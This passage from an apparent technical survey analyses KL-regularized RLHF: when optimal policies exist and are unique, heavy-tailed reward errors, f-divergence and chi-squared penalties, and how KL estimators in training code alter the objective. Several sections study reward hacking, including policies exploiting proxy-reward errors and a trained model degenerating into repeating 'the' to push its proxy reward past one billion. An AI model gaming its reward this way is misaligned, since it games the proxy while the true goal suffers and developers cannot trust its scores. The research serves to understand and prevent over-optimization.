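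Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for optimization that keeps only responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold t. They again assume that error and utility are independent. If the error has a sufficiently regular heavy tail, much heavier than that of utility, then average utility returns to its original value as t rises. If the error's tail falls faster than any exponential and utility has no upper limit, average utility grows without bound. They also simulated independent error and utility, drawing up to 65,536 samples and keeping the one with the highest proxy reward. Utility rose steadily when the error was normal. With lognormal or Student-t errors, it rose and then declined, in most cases after 100 to 1,000 samples.

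Real reward models probably violate independence, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. They offer a counterexample in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is light-tailed and unbiased at every level of utility, yet very high proxy rewards come almost entirely from the noisy middle range. (Kwa and colleagues state that average utility tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, because the upper end of the noisy range has a head start, but it still stays bounded.)

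Data on mathematics problems suggest a similar pattern. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but incorrect ones often had a larger variance. Suppose half the reference model's answers are correct and scores are normally distributed, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 for correct answers, and mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 for incorrect ones. The optimal policy is then correct 59% of the time at β = 1, 38% at β = 0.5 and 0.002% at β = 0.2. An optimal policy exists at every β, but it becomes almost always wrong as the penalty weakens.

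Other work on Goodhart's law also finds that tails matter but do not alone determine the outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that long-tailed gaps between a goal and its measure make harm from optimizing the measure more likely. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) drops the independence assumption and constructs a case in which large errors coincide with low values of the goal. In this case, optimization drives the goal towards zero, and does so faster when the error's power-law tail is lighter.

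### Measured reward tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. The Pythia model's scores on 30,000 sequences of random tokens looked approximately normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but its scores on 16,000 texts sampled from Llama 7B-chat also looked approximately normal. The test on Llama's texts is more relevant because the reference model in RLHF also produces ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed rewards as strong evidence of light-tailed errors, though they cannot observe the errors directly.

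Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's texts, but its log-probability under Llama was −1,340. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would raise average reward by about 0.02 and KL divergence from Llama by 13.35 nats. By the exponential formula, this sequence would take up half of the optimal policy's probability only if β were below about 0.0014. However, the search covered a tiny part of the space, and many such sequences together could matter at a larger β.

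Later measurements mostly agree that high rewards are not heavy-tailed:

- *BEACON* (2025) reports approximately normal scores from a Nemotron reward model, with occasional outliers on the low side.
- *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 on competition mathematics problems. The bulk of the scores was skewed and had several peaks, but the top 20% fitted a normal tail in all nine additional cases it checked.
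- *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) scored 8,192 responses to each prompt. All four distributions it displays have their longer tail on the low side, where it cannot make Z infinite.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) scales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, so an optimal policy exists for all 500 prompts it studies. The paper does find tails ranging from light to heavy across these prompts, but it uses "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score near the maximum.

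Estimates of tail shape are also easy to get wrong. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) studied the tail index, which is positive for power laws, zero for exponential decay and negative for a tail with a hard upper limit. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model seemed to raise the index of its toxicity scores by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. Scores between 0 and 1 also gave indices of 0.9 to 1.2, which looked like very heavy tails. After the scores were converted to log-odds and the tail cutoff was raised, the indices were between −0.18 and 0. Even a correct index of zero would not prove that an optimum exists, because lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed and also have an index of zero.

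A larger difficulty is that the optimal policy lies far from anything a sample contains. If rewards are normal with standard deviation 1, the tilt raises their average by 1/β. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's typical response scores ten standard deviations above the reference average, a level that the reference model exceeds with probability 8 × 10⁻²⁴. Scores from 10,000 responses can support a normal fit only up to about four standard deviations, so predictions beyond that are extrapolation.

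Training may also find extreme rewards. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) accept that open reward models look light-tailed on familiar prompts. But when they trained a policy to attack a reward model directly with strings of tokens, under a KL penalty, the policy's rewards developed an upper tail heavier than normal. Optimization can therefore reach reward errors that ordinary sampling seldom reveals. The result does not show that Z is infinite, because Z depends on the reference model's tail rather than the trained policy's.

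### An entropy bonus without a reference model

Some methods drop the reference model and reward randomness instead. Their objective is the average reward plus α times the policy's entropy, which is the average of −log π(y). This is equivalent to a KL penalty whose reference gives every string a weight of 1. These weights add up to infinity over all finite strings, so the reference is not a probability distribution, and the argument that an optimal policy exists for bounded rewards fails.

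Perlaza, Bisson and colleagues (2022) treat such references in general in *Empirical Risk Minimization with Relative Entropy Regularization*. They minimize a nonnegative loss, equivalent to maximizing a reward that never exceeds zero. If the reference is a probability distribution, a solution always exists. Otherwise, they guarantee one only when the partition function is finite.

With an entropy bonus, the partition function Z is the sum of exp(r(y)/α) over all strings. If rewards have a lower limit, every term is at least some fixed positive number, so the sum is infinite and the objective has no upper bound for any positive α. For example, a policy that chooses n tokens uniformly at random can make the objective arbitrarily large by increasing n. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token adds 10.8 nats of entropy. If reward depended only on length, it would have to fall by more than 10.8α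 per token for Z to be finite.

With a length limit, an optimal policy exists again, but it is not useful. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and α = 0.05. Reward can then change a string's relative weight by a factor of at most e²⁰, or about 5 × 10⁸, while three more tokens multiply the number of strings by about 10¹⁴, so nearly all the optimal policy's responses are within two tokens of the limit. These responses look random because sensible texts make up far less than one in 5 × 10⁸ of all long strings.

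Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, write the optimal policy for this objective as exp(r/α)/Z. Because longer responses trivially raise the entropy term, they divide each response's log-probability by its length in their experiments. This limits the entropy term, but it also makes the effective temperature depend on length, so the formula no longer gives the optimal policy.

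Çağatan and Akgün trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, every model trained with the entropy bonus over-optimized the proxy, while training with a KL penalty worked well. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model trained stably with the bonus, but it did about as well without it. They ran each setting with only one random seed, so differences between model sizes may be noise. It is clearer that the bonus did not replace the reference model, because that result recurs across settings.

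### Why finite context windows do not settle the matter

A language model has a finite vocabulary and a finite context window, and a reward model gives each text a finite score. Every real reward distribution is therefore bounded, so an optimal policy always exists and none of the infinite cases can happen. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote. They count a reward as effectively heavy-tailed if it reaches sufficiently large values and a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well within its range.

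The objection is correct that an optimal policy exists, so the second premise holds after all for KL-penalized training. But the optimal policy may then depend on the upper limit itself. If the earlier power-law reward, which exceeds t with probability 1/t², is cut off at 100, the optimal policy at β = 1 has an average reward of about 99. It spends more than 60% of its probability on rewards above 99, which the reference model earns about twice in a million responses. Raising the cutoff to 200 raises the average to about 199. Predicting this policy requires knowing the highest reward that any permitted response can earn, which no practical sample reveals.

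Kwa and colleagues produced a failure of this kind in a model with a finite response set. They trained Pythia 1B with PPO on responses of at most 256 tokens, using a proxy reward with an artificial, heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the". The training code adjusted β to keep KL divergence near a target. Midway through the run, the model still wrote reasonable text but used "the" more than usual. Later its responses were mostly that word, and the proxy reward passed one billion.

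Clipping the reward would have prevented this, as Kwa and colleagues point out. A smaller range of rewards also lowers the maximum factor, exp((r_max − r_min)/β), by which the optimal policy can amplify any response. Clipping is a drawback when extreme outcomes matter. For example, a stock-trading agent rewarded on clipped profit has no reason to avoid a ruinous loss more than a large one.

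## When the optimal policy is unique, and what other regularizers change

If an objective has several maximizers, the trained model's behaviour depends on which one the algorithm reaches, so knowing the objective is not enough to predict it. The earlier identity shows that the KL-penalized objective J has at most one maximizer for any positive β. A second argument, based on the strict convexity of the penalty, shows the same for KL and several other penalties.

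### Strict convexity

Averaging two different policies gives a mixture in which each response has the mean of its two probabilities. The mixture's average reward is the mean of the two policies' average rewards. If the penalty is strictly convex, the mixture's penalty is lower than the mean of the two penalties, so its score J is higher than the mean of the two scores. Two different policies therefore can't both be optimal, because their mixture would score higher than either. In the toy case at β = 1, the policy (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) scores 0.559 and always answering C scores −0.996, for a mean of −0.219. Their mixture, (0.20, 0.20, 0.60), scores 0.204.

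The same argument applies when training must satisfy a constraint. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) considers maximizing one reward r₁, such as safety, while keeping the average of a second reward r₂, such as helpfulness, above a floor. If two policies meet the floor, so does any mixture of them, so the optimum is again unique. It is the tilted distribution for the combined reward r₁ + λr₂, where the multiplier λ is zero if the floor makes no difference.

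Uniqueness can fail in practice for two reasons. A network that can represent two policies usually can't represent their mixture, so J may have several maximizers within a policy class. J also averages over training prompts, so a policy can give any response to a prompt that never comes up in training and still be optimal.

### Pass/fail rewards and the limit of small β

Suppose a program gives a reward of 1 to answers that pass and 0 to answers that fail. At β = 0, J is the pass rate, so every policy that always gives passing answers is optimal. Dymetman contrasts this with the case where a single response has the highest reward, so the only optimal policy is to always give that response.

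A positive β restores uniqueness. Let A₁ be the reference model's pass rate and A₀ = 1 − A₁ its failure rate. Then Z = A₀ + A₁e^(1/β), and the optimal policy passes with probability

A₁e^(1/β) / ( A₀ + A₁e^(1/β) )

The tilt multiplies the odds of passing by e^(1/β). It does not change the relative odds of the passing answers, so as β falls to 0 the optimal policy approaches the reference model conditioned on passing, which gives each passing answer the probability π_ref(y)/A₁. Among policies that always pass, this conditioned model has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model, −log A₁.

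Dymetman proves that the convergence holds in one direction of KL divergence and fails in the other. KL(conditioned ‖ tilted) equals minus the logarithm of the tilted policy's pass rate, so it goes to zero as that rate approaches one. KL(tilted ‖ conditioned) is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted policy still gives failing answers a little probability and the conditioned model gives them none. For the same reason, a developer can't train towards the conditioned model by minimizing KL(policy ‖ conditioned), which is infinite for any standard language model. The developer can instead minimize KL(conditioned ‖ policy), which amounts to supervised training on the reference model's own passing answers.

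At small β, the optimal policy is unique, but other policies can score almost as well. For example, a policy might always repeat one correct answer that makes up a thousandth of the reference model's passing probability. Its KL divergence from the reference model is log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, higher than the conditioned model's. Its J is therefore lower by 6.9β, which is 0.069 at β = 0.01 and approaches zero as β does.

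Among imperfect policies, one far from the conditioned model can also have a higher J than one close to it. In an example of Dymetman's, the reference model gives five responses the probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass. One candidate policy is the conditioned model with 7% of its probability moved to failing responses. A second puts 88% of its probability on the third response and passes 98% of the time. The total variation distance from the conditioned model (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability) is 0.07 for the first candidate and 0.54 for the second. The second still has the higher J when β is below about 0.064, because its pass rate is five percentage points higher. This ranking matters whenever a network can't represent the optimum.

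The pass-rate formula can be turned around to find the β that gives a target pass rate μ:

1/β = log( μ/(1 − μ) ) + log( A₀/A₁ )

Dymetman calculates that a 90% target requires β ≈ 0.23 if the reference model passes 10% of the time, β ≈ 0.45 if it passes half the time, and no tilt if it already passes 90%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 1.76 nats in the first case and 0.37 in the second. Using the same β for reference models with different pass rates therefore sets different targets. Dymetman suggests choosing μ, estimating A₁ from a batch of samples, and computing β from the two values.

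Prompts also differ in difficulty, which complicates this advice because a single β sets a different target pass rate for each starting pass rate. At the β that raises a 10% pass rate to 90%, the optimal policy raises a 1% pass rate only to 45%, and a 0.01% pass rate to 0.8%.

### Penalties from other divergences

KL divergence belongs to a large family, the f-divergences. Each comes from a convex function f with f(1) = 0:

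D_f(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y) · f( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

The choice f(t) = t log t gives the usual penalty, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which papers on fine-tuning call reverse KL. Choosing f(t) = −log t gives forward KL, KL(π_ref ‖ π), and f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-squared divergence.

If f is strictly convex, the mixture argument applies unchanged and there is at most one optimum. Total variation distance has f(t) = ½|t − 1|, which is linear on either side of 1, so the optimum may not be unique. In the toy case at β = 1, moving probability from B to C increases both the reward and the penalty by one unit per unit moved. Every policy that never answers A and gives B a probability between 0 and 0.25 scores 1.05, the maximum.

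Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Risk Minimization with f-Divergence Regularization*, prove a general theorem. They minimize a loss, so r here is minus their loss, and their λ is β. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- f is strictly convex and differentiable.
- Some constant c makes g((r(y) − c)/β) positive for every response in the reference model's support and gives it an average of 1 under the reference model. Here g is the inverse of the derivative f′.

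The unique optimal policy is then

π(y) = π_ref(y) · g( (r(y) − c)/β )

The formula comes from the same Lagrange condition as before, r(y) − β · f′(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = c. The first assumption is easy to check, so existence depends on the second. Raising c lowers the ratio π/π_ref for every response, so at most one value of c can make the ratios average to 1. With reverse KL, g is an exponential, so changing c multiplies all the ratios by the same factor, and any finite Z can be scaled to 1.

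Other penalties can limit how low c can go. If f′ never exceeds some number u, then (r − c)/β must stay below u, so c can't fall below r_max − βu. If the average is still less than 1 at that limit, no value of c makes it equal 1. If f′ has no upper limit, any reward with an upper limit has an optimal policy, provided the formula is allowed to set some probabilities to zero.

The theorem does not allow zeros, and Daunas and colleagues leave existence open when its assumptions fail. For finite response sets, *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* shows that the objective has exactly one optimum for every strictly convex f that is smooth for positive t, as long as the reference model gives every response nonzero probability. Where the formula would give a negative ratio, the optimal ratio is zero. This result covers language models, so for these penalties the premise of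 a single optimum holds over the set of all policies.

For all of these penalties, π(y)/π_ref(y) depends on the response only through its reward, so responses with equal reward keep their relative odds from π_ref, as they do under reverse KL. With pass/fail rewards, changing the penalty changes the pass rate at a given β but not the optimal policy's relative odds among correct answers.

*Equivalence of Empirical Risk Minimization to Regularization on the Family of f-Divergences* (Daunas, Esnaola and colleagues, 2024) also proves that one f-divergence can replace another if the loss is transformed to match. For instance, the chi-squared optimum is the reverse-KL optimum for a reward transformed by a logarithm, which compresses high scores. The transformation includes the constant c, so it differs from prompt to prompt.

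### Reverse KL, forward KL and chi-squared compared

The constants Λ and τ in this table make the probabilities sum to one, and Λ is larger than every reward.

| Penalty | Optimal policy | What the reward must satisfy | Responses with zero probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | π_ref · exp(r/β) / Z | exp(r/β) and r · exp(r/β) have finite averages under π_ref | None in the support |
| Forward KL | π_ref · β / (Λ − r) | It has an upper limit, and β is large enough | None in the support |
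| Chi-squared | π_ref · max(0, 1 + (r − τ)/(2β)) | A finite variance under π_ref is enough | Those with reward at or below τ − 2β |

*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the forward-KL formula for finite response sets and bounded rewards. In the toy case, the three penalties give quite different policies.

| Penalty | A, B, C at β = 1 | A, B, C at β = 0.1 |
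|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.400, 0.389, 0.211 | 0.00000003, 0.0002, 0.9998 |
| Forward KL | 0.331, 0.225, 0.444 | 0.035, 0.025, 0.940 |
| Chi-squared | 0.578, 0.331, 0.091 | 0, 0.625, 0.375 |

The strength of the regularization at a given β differs between rows. For example, the chi-squared divergence is about twice the KL divergence close to the reference model. The regularizers also distribute probability differently. Forward KL moves a lot of probability to the best response but leaves the worst one at 3.5%, because it heavily penalizes giving very little probability to a response that the reference model often produces. Chi-squared instead removes A completely at β = 0.1 but still gives B more probability than C. When β is 0.025 or less, it removes B too, so the optimal policy always answers C.

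**Forward KL and rare responses.** Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, so it barely penalizes extra probability on a response the reference model almost never gives. Moving 1% of a policy's probability from the reference model's responses to any single response adds at most about 0.01 nats, however rare that response is. If rewards have no upper limit, a policy can put that 1% on better and better responses, so J has no upper limit either. This happens even with normally distributed rewards, for which J does have an upper limit under reverse KL.

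An upper limit on rewards isn't always enough. Suppose the reward of the reference model's responses has density 2(1 − r) between 0 and 1. The normalization condition requires β/(Λ − r) to average 1, and the average is largest when Λ is as small as possible, at Λ = 1:

∫₀¹ 2(1 − r) · β/(1 − r) dr = 2β

For β < 1/2, this is less than 1, and no optimal policy exists. At β = 0.25, the formula accounts for only half the probability. Policies can approach a score of 0.528 by putting the other half on rewards closer and closer to 1, but none reaches it. If we replace the continuous rewards with a very fine finite grid, an optimal policy exists, but it gives about half its probability to the highest-reward response, however rare that response is under the reference model.

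The 2024 paper by Daunas and colleagues gives a similar example with a squared loss and a forward-KL penalty, where a solution exists only when the penalty's weight is at least 1/2. Their 2026 paper lists the Hellinger divergence, f(t) = (1 − √t)², among the penalties that always have a solution, but a solution can fail to exist because the slope of f never exceeds 1. For example, if rewards have density 3(1 − r)², the ratios average at most 3β², so there is no optimum for β below 0.577.

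Forward KL also stays finite when a policy adds responses that the reference model never gives, whereas reverse KL becomes infinite. Daunas and colleagues find that the optimal policy and the reference model have the same support under their theorem's assumptions, but they consider only policies that stay inside the reference model's support.

**Chi-squared and heavy tails.** If rewards have standard deviation σ under the reference model, no policy can raise the average reward by more than σ times the square root of its chi-squared divergence from that model. So with a chi-squared penalty, an optimum exists for every β whenever the variance is finite. This holds for lognormal rewards, even though J has no upper bound for them under reverse KL at any β.

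In the earlier construction by Kwa and colleagues, the KL divergence of the policies falls towards zero as the threshold rises, but the chi-squared divergence stays at about 100. The power-law reward has infinite variance, so even a chi-squared penalty leaves no optimum. If the reward exceeded t with probability 1/t³ instead of 1/t², its variance would be finite, and the chi-squared divergence needed for the same construction would rise from 100,000 at a threshold of a thousand to 100 million at a threshold of a million.

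*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) analyses the sum of the KL and chi-squared penalties, f(t) = t log t + (t − 1)², whose derivative runs from minus infinity to infinity. The KL part keeps every probability positive, and the chi-squared part makes the ratio of optimal to reference probability grow roughly linearly at high rewards instead of exponentially. The paper's theory doesn't cover pure chi-squared or total variation, because it requires a formula for the optimal policy that never gives zero probability. In simulations with ten possible actions, the paper's algorithms came closer to the optimum under the mixed penalty than under KL alone. This result is about how fast an algorithm learns each optimum and doesn't show which optimum people would prefer.

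*Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* proves that when the penalty is a weighted sum of reverse-KL penalties to several reference models, the optimal policy is still a single tilted distribution. The distribution being tilted is the normalized geometric mean of the references. A geometric mean is small whenever one of its terms is small, so a low probability under any one reference can make a response rare. If two equally weighted references give a response probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the geometric mean before normalization is 0.022, while the ordinary average is 0.25.

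### Chi-squared penalties and reward hacking

Reward hacking means that a policy scores well on a proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a reasonable proxy as one that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's own behaviour. They count it as hacking when optimization leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. If the correlation is ρ, they prove that

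(gain in true reward)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ (gain in proxy reward)/σ_proxy − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ]

where χ² is the chi-squared divergence from the reference policy and both standard deviations are measured under that policy. To see why, split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and an error uncorrelated with it. A policy can exploit the error only by making responses with large errors more common, and the square root of the chi-squared divergence limits how far that can shift an average. KL divergence gives no such limit when errors are heavy-tailed.

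The same quantity appears in the analysis of training on preference pairs. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a chi-squared variant of preference optimization. The paper's bound on a fitted reward's error under a new policy grows with the square root of that policy's chi-squared divergence.

The bound by Laidlaw and colleagues guarantees an improvement only when its right-hand side is positive. With ρ = 0.5, the proxy gain must be at least 87% of the largest gain possible at that divergence. The chi-squared formula gives a stronger guarantee when β is large enough that no probability reaches zero. The true reward rises by exactly the covariance of the two rewards divided by 2β, so optimizing any positively correlated proxy increases the true reward. Once some probabilities are zero, this calculation no longer applies and hacking becomes possible.

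To match their bound, Laidlaw and colleagues penalize the square root of the chi-squared divergence, with weight σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²). This penalty is not strictly convex, because a policy that moves twice as far from the reference in the same direction incurs exactly twice the penalty. At a weight equal to σ_proxy, a line of policies are all optimal. At any lower weight, including the recommended one, the optimal policy moves away from the reference at least until the lowest-scoring response has zero probability. In the toy case, the optimal policy never answers A at any weight below 0.572.

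In the earlier example of a flawed proxy, half of the reference model's answers are correct. Correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers vary more. With the best β for each penalty, the reverse-KL optimum is correct 60% of the time and the chi-squared optimum 65%. If we instead choose each β so that both reach an average score of 3.9, they are correct 39% and 40% of the time. Both become almost always wrong as β approaches zero. In this example, chi-squared improves the best result somewhat, but its main benefit is that choosing too small a β does less damage.

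The experiments by Laidlaw and colleagues are consistent with this. For RLHF, they used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger, more robust one as the true reward. They also tested simulated tasks, including insulin dosing for diabetes patients, where the proxy put too much weight on cost. The table gives the median true reward over five random seeds at the best penalty weight, with the standard deviation for the RLHF runs.

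| Training | RLHF | Insulin dosing (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy, no training | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 ± 0.80 | −599.0 |
| KL between action choices | 16.81 ± 0.27 | −73.4 |
| Chi-squared between action choices | 16.94 ± 0.07 | −74.8 |
| KL between states and actions visited | same as for action choices | −48.9 |
| Chi-squared between states and actions visited | same as for action choices | −47.6 |

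For RLHF, either penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. Chi-squared's advantage over KL, 0.13, is smaller than the variation between seeds under KL, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared reaches a better optimum. However, chi-squared worked over a wider range of penalty weights. The "true" reward was itself a model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

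In insulin dosing, the choice of divergence mattered much less than whether the penalty compared individual choices or the situations reached. Small changes in each dose barely increase a penalty on individual choices, but they can add up to dangerous glucose levels, which a penalty on the situations reached does reflect. The two kinds of penalty are the same when a model gives one response to one prompt, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

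## Whether reinforcement learning reaches the optimal policy

A training run can fail to reach π* because the network cannot represent it, because the code optimizes something other than J, or because the run stops too early. Researchers have shown all three on problems small enough to compute π* exactly. The evidence is less direct for full-size language models.

### The closest policy a network can represent

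The identity J(q) = β log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π*) holds for every policy, including those in a restricted policy class. The best policy in the class is therefore the one with the smallest KL(q ‖ π*), called the projection of π* onto the class. The class includes the reference model, because training starts there, so the projection is at least as close to π* as the reference model is. This guarantee is weak when β is small, because the reference model can then be far from π*. In the toy case, the reference model's KL divergence to π* is 0.209 nats at β = 1 and 13.5 nats at β = 0.1.

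A real network may be unable to represent the optimal policy, even though next-token probabilities can in principle express any distribution over finite responses. The network must compute these probabilities from the prefix with a fixed amount of computation per token, but the optimal probabilities depend on the soft value V, which averages over every continuation. Suppose a program accepts only responses that begin with the solution to a hard puzzle. At small β, the optimal policy almost always starts with the right first token, so a network that matches it must solve much of the puzzle before producing any output. Dymetman cites proofs that no standard language model can match the reference model conditioned on passing certain quite simple checks.

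A restricted class can also have several best policies. Suppose a response consists of two coin flips, the reference model flips fairly, and the reward is 1 if the flips match. At β = 0.1, π* splits nearly all its probability evenly between two heads and two tails. If the class contains only policies that flip the coins independently, no policy in the class can do this. Two policies then tie for best, one that almost always gives two heads and one that almost always gives two tails. Both score 0.861, compared with 0.931 for π* and 0.5 for the reference model. Such a tie occurs at every β below 0.5.

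There may be no best policy. A network turns scores called logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates and normalizes them. If the network first squashes its logits with a function that approaches a cap without reaching it, every policy may have a slightly better one nearby. This matters little in practice, since policies near the limit behave alike.

Dymetman tested projection on a problem with 27 possible responses, the three-token sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens match, so nine pass. The reference model chooses each token using all the earlier ones, and its sequences pass about 35% of the time. The trained policy is a bigram model, which chooses each token using only the one before it, so its last token cannot depend directly on its first. Dymetman ran gradient ascent on J from the reference model, using exact sums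 instead of samples.

As β fell, the pass rate rose to nearly 1 and the entropy dropped from about 3.1 to 0.04 nats. The conditioned model (the reference model restricted to passing sequences) has an entropy of about 2.0 nats. At β = 0.2, the trained policy put 63% of its probability on (0,0,0), 20% on (1,1,1) and 14% on (2,2,2). The share on (0,0,0) rose to 97% at β = 0.1 and 99.6% at β = 0.01. The trained policy's total variation distance from the conditioned model settled near 0.67, although a direct search found a bigram policy at a distance of about 0.37. At β = 0.1 and below, π* is within 0.0001 of the conditioned model, so the distances to π* are nearly the same. Repeating the experiment with eight randomly generated reference models gave the same pattern.

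The restricted class explains only part of the collapse that Dymetman attributes to it. In a bigram model, the first and last tokens are independent once the middle token is fixed. They can match every time only if the middle token determines both, so a bigram policy that always passes can produce at most three of the nine passing sequences. One such policy produces (0,0,0), (1,1,1) and (2,2,2) in the reference model's proportions. These sequences have about 51% of the conditioned model's probability, so the policy's distance from the conditioned model is about 0.49. The policy is also about 0.4 nats closer to the reference model than one that always produces (0,0,0), so it has a higher J at every β. The restricted class can therefore account for a distance of up to about 0.49, and the rest of the 0.67 comes from gradient ascent stopping at a worse policy than the class allows.

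Closeness to π* also conflicts with a high pass rate here. The bigram policy that minimizes the KL divergence in the other direction, KL(conditioned ‖ policy), keeps far more variety but passes only 39% of the time. A developer who mainly wants correct answers might well prefer the collapsed policy.

### How the KL estimate changes the objective

Exact KL divergence requires a sum over every possible response, so training code estimates it from samples. The plainest estimate, K1, is the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) of a sampled response. Many projects prefer K3:

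K3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log( π(y)/π_ref(y) )

K3 has the same average as K1, is never negative, and usually varies less. The code can subtract either estimate from the reward, as in InstructGPT, or add it to the loss, the function the software differentiates to find the next update.

*On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) explains why it matters whether the KL estimate is placed in the reward or in the loss. KL divergence depends on the policy twice, because the policy determines both which responses are sampled and the log-ratio of each one. Automatic differentiation tracks only the change in log-ratios when the estimate is in the loss, while the update tracks only the change in which responses are sampled when the estimate is in the reward. With the K1 estimator, the log-ratio part averages to zero, so placing the estimate in the reward gives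 the correct gradient on average, and placing it in the loss adds only noise.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) trained language models with both estimates in both places. The table shows their results and the divergence that each version penalizes, on average, when the policy makes a single choice. Forward KL still means KL(π_ref ‖ π), which some of these papers call reverse KL.

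| Estimate and placement | What the update penalizes | Training runs |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) minus forward KL | Collapsed |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL | Stable |

Tang and Munos show that a loss term equal to half the squared log-ratio also gives the intended gradient, even though it is a biased estimate of the divergence. In general, how accurately a term estimates a quantity doesn't determine how accurately it estimates that quantity's gradient.

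Putting K3 in the reward fails because of the minus sign in the table. The update penalizes KL(π ‖ π_ref) but rewards forward KL, which grows without limit as the policy's probability of any response that the reference model gives approaches zero. The effective objective therefore has no upper bound and no optimal policy. For the toy policy (0.40, 0.40, 0.20), the correct penalty would lower the logit of B, which is already more common than under the reference model, but K3 in the reward raises it. Shah and colleagues suggest that bias and variance caused the collapse, which happened at all four values of β they tried, from 0.05 to 1. The unbounded objective is a more specific explanation. It also applies to sequences, where the same extra term rewards forward KL at every token.

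With K3 in the loss, the optimal policy is the forward-KL one, which at small β leaves far more probability on bad responses than π* does. In simulations with 100 possible responses and random rewards, Tang and Munos found that policies trained this way kept approaching the forward-KL optimum as the number of samples per update increased, while their distance from π* levelled off.

Shah and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics. With β = 0.05, K1 in the reward outperformed K3 in the loss on every evaluation. For Qwen, the average relative gain was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions outside the training domain. For Llama, the gains were 16% and 4%. These results favour K1 in the reward as a default, but they provide little evidence of how close either run came to π*. The two versions have different optimal policies at the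 same β, and a higher test score does not show which run came closer to its own.

In large training runs, a slightly outdated copy of the policy often generates the responses, which biases the gradients of all four versions. Shah and colleagues tested copies up to 20 updates old on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. The two stable versions remained stable, but training without any penalty became unstable.

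**Penalties on single tokens.** A loss with a separate penalty for each token also leaves out how a token affects later penalties. Consider the earlier two-token example, where B and C begin with the same token v. Suppose the code computes each token's penalty correctly but penalizes the first token only for its own log-ratio. After v, the policy still converges to the optimal choice between B and C. For the first token, however, training credits v with the full average reward that follows, 1.352, without subtracting the 0.100 nats of divergence at the second token. The policy settles at a probability of 0.624 for v instead of 0.600. The error is small here, but it can arise at many more tokens in a response of several hundred. Tang and Munos note that with K3, such a loss is not even part of the gradient of any standard divergence between whole responses.

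How much these errors matter depends on how far the policy moves. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics with β = 0.001, and found that the correct token-level gradient and K3 in the loss gave similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence. They attribute this to the low divergence in these runs, since forward and reverse KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference model. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, starting far from the target. The model made little progress with K3 in the loss, more with the correct token-level gradient, and more still with gradients that included the effects on later tokens.

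Some code clips the log-ratio to the range from −τ to τ so that rare responses cannot produce extreme penalties. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) proves that a smaller τ reduces sampling noise but leaves a mismatch with J that more data cannot remove. Once a response's probability exceeds e^τ times its reference probability, raising it further does not increase the penalty on each sample of that response. In the toy case with β = 1 and τ = 1, always answering C scores 1.0 under the clipped penalty and π* scores 0.652. Under J their scores are −0.996 and 0.559, so clipping reverses their order.

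PPO's own clipping is a different mechanism. It limits how far one round of updates can move the policy away from the one that generated the samples, and it has no effect at a policy that the updates leave unchanged.

### What GRPO optimizes

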